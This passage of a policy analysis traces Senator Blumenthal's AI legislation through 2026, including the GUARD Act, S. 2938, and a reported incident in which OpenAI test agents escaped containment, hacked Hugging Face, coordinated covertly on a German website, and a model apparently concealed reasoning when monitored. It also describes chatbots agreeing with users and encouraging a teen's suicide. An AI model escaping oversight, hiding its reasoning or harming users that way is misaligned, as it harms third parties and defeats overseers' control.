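The critics Politico quoted also had objections unrelated to funding. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential danger would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies such as licensing, which she said would entrench the biggest companies because only some could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", although Anthropic was one of the companies it would supposedly favour.

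Who is right depends on where Congress sets the threshold. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, when few companies could build anything comparable. A threshold fixed at that level would cover more companies, including smaller ones, as the technology became cheaper, and Raji's objection would grow stronger each year.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would get "one shot" at AI before it lost interest. If so, time spent on a hypothetical disaster leaves less for other problems, even if the disaster is possible. But there is little sign that fear of extinction held back the bills that stalled in 2024. Amy Klobuchar told the September hearing that her two bills on election deepfakes had cleared committee and that Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, was holding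 them up. The Senate had already passed Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3.

Others joined the wider debate about AI rules without addressing Blumenthal's hearings. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a different committee in June 2024 that Congress should look for gaps in existing law and fill them with "targeted remedies", according to the institute's *Witnesses warn lawmakers against overregulating AI at joint economics hearing*. His approach would deal with fraud and bioweapons separately. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, which focuses mostly on present-day harms, examines approval before release. Blumenthal ended the September hearing by citing the same model, the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that a new drug be safe and effective.

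No critic seems to have objected that the September 2024 hearing mixed unlike risks. A Princeton researcher who attended listed election security, voice cloning, AGI and bioweapons together in CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* without objecting to the combination. The next month, Time published a commentary calling for more attention to AGI.

### The witnesses' common ground

Saunders anticipated the objection, telling the senators that he and the other witnesses might have different concerns but could agree on ways to address them. His proposals included legal protection for whistleblowers, testing by outsiders before and after release, an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency. Toner proposed similar measures, along with research on how to measure AI, more technical experts in government and clearer liability. She argued that these measures would help with harms from existing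 AI and prepare the government for more advanced systems.

Harris had reached the same view from the other side. Stuart Russell had invited him to conferences full of scientists trying to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, and Harris, a sociologist by training, was unsure what to think of their fear. But they agreed on almost all policy questions, and both he and the scientists wanted liability, licensing and registration. Many of the scientists also worried about deepfakes.

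This agreement carries some weight because the witnesses held different views of the danger. Mitchell told the hearing that she did not know what human-level intelligence in a machine would mean, and that pursuing AGI might be a mistake in itself. But the measures they agreed on most easily are ways to gather information. An audit can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not settle whether a regulator may block it. Toner presented her measures as groundwork, much as Amodei had in July 2023 when he called testing a scaffold.

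Mitchell went further and wrote that the solutions to current harms and existential risk are "largely the same". She reasoned that a model trained on images of children or bomb-making instructions can probably generate them too. Companies could therefore test how each kind of data changes a model's behaviour, repeat the tests as models grow, and leave out data that leads to behaviour they don't want. This approach suits sexual images of children, and it might suit pathogens, since a developer could remove the most dangerous biology. It wouldn't prevent voice cloning, because the software needs only ordinary speech. It is also doubtful for loss of control, because a system could work out for itself that it should resist being switched off, as Bengio had warned, without having read an example. Mitchell acknowledged that experts disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything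 in their data.

Whistleblower protection is the measure most likely to address both kinds of risk, but the framework left it out. Saunders said that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company, or else lose their equity. Toner explained that existing law helps little because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and many dangerous practices in AI are legal. With broader protection, an employee could report weak security around a powerful model, or a sexual-image generator that the company knows children are using. Blumenthal called the gap "really important".

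### A cloned voice and a pathogen

Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for bail money, and someone else uses AI to help make a pathogen.

Licensing would do more about the pathogen. Biologists can test a general-purpose model for dangerous help before its release, but the framework would require only that developers have a testing programme and does not state what result should stop a release. Saunders proposed filling this gap with requirements written in advance, which would apply once a test found a dangerous ability. Voice-cloning software might not need a licence unless the regulator decided that it was high-risk. If it did need one, a test would only confirm that the software imitates voices, which is its purpose. The regulator could require proof that the speaker had consented, but that would extend licensing to many small companies, as Raji feared.

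Neither licence would help much with a model that anyone can download. Harris told the senators that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 included child sexual abuse images. He said that after one company took down its copy of the model, people uploaded dozens more. He urged Congress not to exempt openly released models. The framework does not mention such models.

Liability works much better for the fraud than for the pathogen, where a lawsuit would come too late, as with Russell's proposal in July 2023. A court can measure the grandmother's loss, and the company may be easier to find than the caller. Toner recalled that when US rules made banks pay for credit card fraud, the banks invented better security. A voice-cloning company that had to repay victims would have a similar reason to check its customers. The victim would still have to prove whose software the fraudster used.

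Labelling could help prove where a recording came from. Mintz's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* (2024) lists the origin of digital content among the four main themes of a Senate hearing on AI scams in November 2024. But a hidden watermark protects the grandmother only if her phone or phone company checks for it, and the fraudster can choose software that doesn't add one. Watermarking instructions for making a virus would not make them less dangerous.

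The consumer protections cover neither case. There is no automated decision about the grandmother for a human to review, and a criminal won't tell her that she is talking to a machine. Control over personal data might let her grandson object to a company's use of his voice, but not to a stranger's use of a clip from social media. Export controls could stop a hostile state from buying an advanced model for its weapons programme, but they would not stop the theft that Saunders described or an attacker inside the United States.

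The oversight body could work on both fraud and pathogens, but in different ways. Fraud produces thousands of complaints, so investigators can look for patterns and pass cases to state attorneys general. With pathogens, they would have to learn from near misses, because the first successful attack might kill many people. The framework's public database of incidents would suit fraud cases, but a detailed account of how a model almost helped someone make a virus should stay secret. The body would need fraud investigators, biologists and enough money to keep them. Blumenthal had stressed the need for such resources in May 2023.

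## 2025 and 2026: children and chatbots, then AI agents out of control

When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Blumenthal lost his chairmanship, but he and Hawley kept working on AI together. Their 2023 framework had put children's safety and advanced AI under one set of rules. In the autumn of 2025 they introduced two bills, one on the most powerful AI systems and one on chatbots and children.

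### The parents' hearing

On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which parents described how their children came to harm after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia's son Sewell had used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who was 16, had used ChatGPT, at first for homework. Both boys took their own lives. According to the official Senate record, Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam had. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child safety group, said that three in four teenagers used AI companions and that only 37% of parents knew their children used AI.

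Garcia and Raine were both suing, and the executives Hawley had invited did not come, so the senators heard only one side. However, the parents quoted from the conversations.

Companies sued over their chatbots had argued that a chatbot is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, or that its words are protected speech. Blumenthal rejected both defences. He said that AI was a product, "like a toaster or an automobile except it's intangible". He also objected to companies blaming parents, which he compared to blaming a driver for a crash when the car had defective brakes.

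He thought the framework might cover these cases, but said they demanded "action on its own as a separate issue". Congress could add measures to the Kids Online Safety Act or write something new. Handling these cases separately made practical sense. Unlike loss of control in September 2025, they involved injuries that had already happened, and parents who knew which companies to blame and were asking for specific remedies such as age limits.

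Yet of the present-day harms Blumenthal has raised, this one may be technically the closest to loss of control. Torney told him that chatbots are designed to agree with their users, which he called "a fatal flaw" when the subject is self-harm. That design resembles the badly chosen objective in Stuart Russell's King Midas problem. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association gave Blumenthal another explanation, that chatbots learn from the whole internet, including forums that encourage self-injury. Better training data might fix that problem, but not the designed tendency to agree. A toaster has neither problem, so comparing chatbots to toasters helps explain who should pay for the damage more than how to prevent it.

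### The GUARD Act

Hawley, Blumenthal and other senators introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. In his office's press release, *Blumenthal & Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, Blumenthal accused AI companies of "pushing treacherous chatbots at kids" in a race to the bottom.

The bill would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Every general chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and none could pose as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-injury or violence. Each offence would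 carry a fine of up to $250,000.

These terms come from the version that the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints the original text beside the reported version. The committee had raised the maximum fine from $100,000 but narrowed the bill in several ways. The original required age checks for all chatbots. It also made it a crime to offer a chatbot that encouraged suicide in a user of any age, whereas the new offence protects only minors. Raine had told the hearing that he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way one had talked to his son.

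It is also unclear how the ban would have applied to Adam. ChatGPT was not sold as a companion, but the new definition includes a chatbot that simulates an emotional relationship and engages with a user's "emotional disclosures". That could describe ChatGPT in his last months, though probably not when he first asked it about homework. A company that can't predict which conversations will turn personal might check everyone's age to be safe, so adults would have to provide identification too. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

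Another amendment further separates Blumenthal's two concerns. Under it, the attorney general could write rules to enforce the GUARD Act, but those rules could not address the development or general operation of AI systems beyond what the Act covers. In July 2023 Dario Amodei had hoped that a law on one danger would serve as scaffolding for others, but the committee ruled that out for the GUARD Act.

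The committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The vote was 22–0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

Blumenthal told the committee that the issue was "a matter of life or death", according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He said that he and Hawley had begun work in 2023 because they foresaw some of these problems. Their framework, which had called for strict limits on generative AI for children, gives this claim some support. He had praised Sam Altman after the first hearing, but now he said of the companies, "I'm done with 'trust us'". He warned that lobbyists would fight the bill with First Amendment arguments.

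His older bill on children, the Kids Online Safety Act, also advanced. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026, but the House had passed its own version and the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The Judiciary Committee, on which Blumenthal sits, had meanwhile advanced a bill that would require platforms to remove unauthorized deepfakes of real people (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). Neither of the bills he and Hawley introduced that autumn mentions voice-cloning fraud, which Blumenthal had acted out at his first AI hearing, though the one on advanced AI does mention jobs.

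### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced this bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, two weeks after the parents testified. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The programme would cover any AI system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, a threshold meant for the largest models.

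The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part and, on request, to give the department their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that did not comply could not release its system, whether as a paid service or as a free download. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

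The department would test for dangerous behaviour, using experts who attack a model as a skilled criminal might. Within 360 days it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. Licensing, the centrepiece of the 2023 framework, is now only one option it might recommend. The bill goes further than the framework did on catastrophic risk. The department would have to assess whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and propose options "including potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

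The bill has no approval step, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval". It doesn't set a pass mark either, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test. William Saunders had wanted to fill the same gap in 2024 with requirements written in advance. The bill requires developers to submit product information only when the department asks, so the sponsors also overstate it slightly when they write in their summaries that developers must do so before release.

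The bill defines loss of control very broadly. A system needs to meet only one of seven conditions, such as breaking a rule its makers set, pursuing goals they did not intend, or subverting a shutdown mechanism, which was the danger behind the "safety brakes" discussion in July 2023. Only the last of the seven mentions harm to humanity. Read literally, the definition includes a chatbot that swears after its maker has told it not to. It also includes one that encourages a child's suicide against company policy, so if the model were large enough, the bill would also cover the harm that Blumenthal called a separate issue.

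The department is supposed to collect data on how likely such incidents are. The definition is so wide that an incident would be almost certain with any current model. Officials would have to rank the incidents by severity, and the bill has no method for doing so. Including small failures has some value, since they may reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster, but a count that mixes bad language with sabotage would be of little use to Congress.

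Despite the split, this bill covers both of Blumenthal's concerns. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and weapons, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) gives civil liberties and labour protections the same prominence as national security. Because the quoted item joins its three harms with "and", a strict reader might conclude that mass layoffs count only if civil liberties and competition suffer as well.

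The larger difficulty is that a laboratory can't test how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs, even if it can show that a model does their work, because layoffs depend on employers. Under the bill, the department's report to Congress would assess AI's threat to labour markets. Like the framework, the bill has no remedy for job losses, Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare".

The threshold could also become outdated quickly. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, then a year after a model barely crossed the threshold, a developer could match it with half the computing power and avoid the programme. The department could propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution.

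### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI had been testing the agents internally. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, summarized later findings in a letter to the company. About 1,200 agents had coordinated, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued.

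In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) alleged that the agents' campaign had been wider than OpenAI admitted. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents, which had used the site to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal also accused OpenAI of restricting the independent audit by METR and Redwood, two organizations that study AI risks. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that the auditors had received data on only one week.

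His other complaint was about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier. Investigators can often reconstruct what an agent was doing from its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Safety researchers had warned that technical changes in Astra could make this harder. Blumenthal thought OpenAI was putting performance and profit ahead of public safety.

He asked for answers to seven questions by 24 September. He wanted a list of every time OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked what the company had withheld from the auditors, why it had released Astra so soon after the breach, and when its board's safety committee had learned what happened. As a senator in the minority, he could not compel the company to hand over records.

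Blumenthal handled his evidence more carefully than he had in 2023. He gave sources for his main allegations and wrote "may have" where the researchers were unsure. But the sources vary in quality. An investigation by METR supports his account of the coordination, while the suggestion that the agents misused still more websites is based on a thread on Hacker News, an internet forum. He also made one claim stronger as the letter went on. Early in the letter, he wrote that Astra "showed signs" of concealing its reasoning when it knew that it was being monitored. By the fifth question, he wrote that OpenAI had "acknowledged" that the model was more prone to attempting to evade monitoring.

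In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had discovered them only after the breach, according to NHPR's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026). That supports Blumenthal's general charge of poor oversight, though it doesn't settle his claim about the auditors. Hawley wrote to Altman separately on 9 September with 16 questions. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the company "reckless" and complained that it had redacted many important details. William Tong, who holds Blumenthal's old post as Connecticut's attorney general, said the state would join a multistate investigation.

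Blumenthal told NHPR that the episode "sounds like science fiction, but it's real", and called it "an imminent present threat". In 2023 he had to rely on forecasts when he talked about machines out of control. Now that an actual incident had harmed someone, he could demand records from the company responsible, as he had always done with fraud.

The breach was a limited but real failure of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and hid what they were doing, which meets the definition in S. 2938 in several ways. A stricter test is whether people can stop or correct the system. OpenAI had at least two warnings before the attack and did not act on them, so the episode is better evidence that a company can fail to notice rogue agents than that it would be unable to stop them. That is still alarming, because a company can't stop agents it hasn't noticed, and Blumenthal's complaint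 about Astra was that the next investigation could be harder.

Blumenthal wrote that the breach showed the need for the "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" that S. 2938 would require. The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026) made the same connection. The bill fits the case less well than these statements suggest. It requires assessments by independent third parties only "to the extent feasible". Its main penalty is a ban on release, which it defines as giving access to people outside the company, but these agents got out during internal tests. The Energy Department might have examined the models earlier and noticed what OpenAI missed, but it could not have ordered the company to halt its tests.

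The bill also leaves out a standing duty to report incidents, which Blumenthal had proposed in July 2023 and included in the framework. Under such a duty, OpenAI would already have had to tell the government much of what he asked for in his first question.

### Opposition from Johnson and Trump

Within a week of the letters to Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They argued that rogue agents had removed any remaining doubt that AI could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly expressed fears about existential risk.

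Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. He thought the warnings of human extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and he warned that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Blumenthal had made much the same argument against a pause in May 2023. But S. 2938 would not impose a moratorium, and OpenAI had just admitted to missing the warning signs in its own tests, which weakens the case for self-policing.

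President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The last point has some merit, since Blumenthal had written that the break-ins could be a federal crime. But hacking laws generally require intent, and no account of the breach suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant it to happen. A prosecution would also come after the damage, whereas S. 2938 is meant to find dangerous behaviour beforehand.

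Hawley presented the bill more modestly than Blumenthal did. He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he wanted "to put a little more process around it". That might appeal to Republicans who oppose regulation but also reject the word "hoax", such as Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who wanted the industry to set rules that Congress could later write into law. But Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to pass. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a different one with Amy Klobuchar. So was Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, which received S. 2938 when it was introduced. The GUARD Act had an easier route through the Judiciary Committee, where grieving parents watched the members vote.

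By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Blumenthal had told NHPR that he planned further legislation. In a 3 November post reproduced on Votewiser's *Richard Blumenthal CT Democratic Senator*, he accused Google of blocking schools from its search engine unless they accepted its AI summaries.

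### The bills in December 2026

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on either bill by early December 2026, though the GUARD Act had been on its calendar since 11 May. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will control the Senate from January. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that they were already debating how to set rules for AI quickly, and that one senator had proposed a select committee, a temporary body devoted to a single subject. Blumenthal could again chair a subcommittee, which would let him call hearings instead of only writing letters. A select committee might take over much of that work, whether or not he was a member.

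The GUARD Act would start the new Congress with broader support than S. 2938. Every member of the Judiciary Committee who voted on the GUARD Act supported it, including the Republicans. Hawley, a Republican, supports S. 2938, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in both houses.
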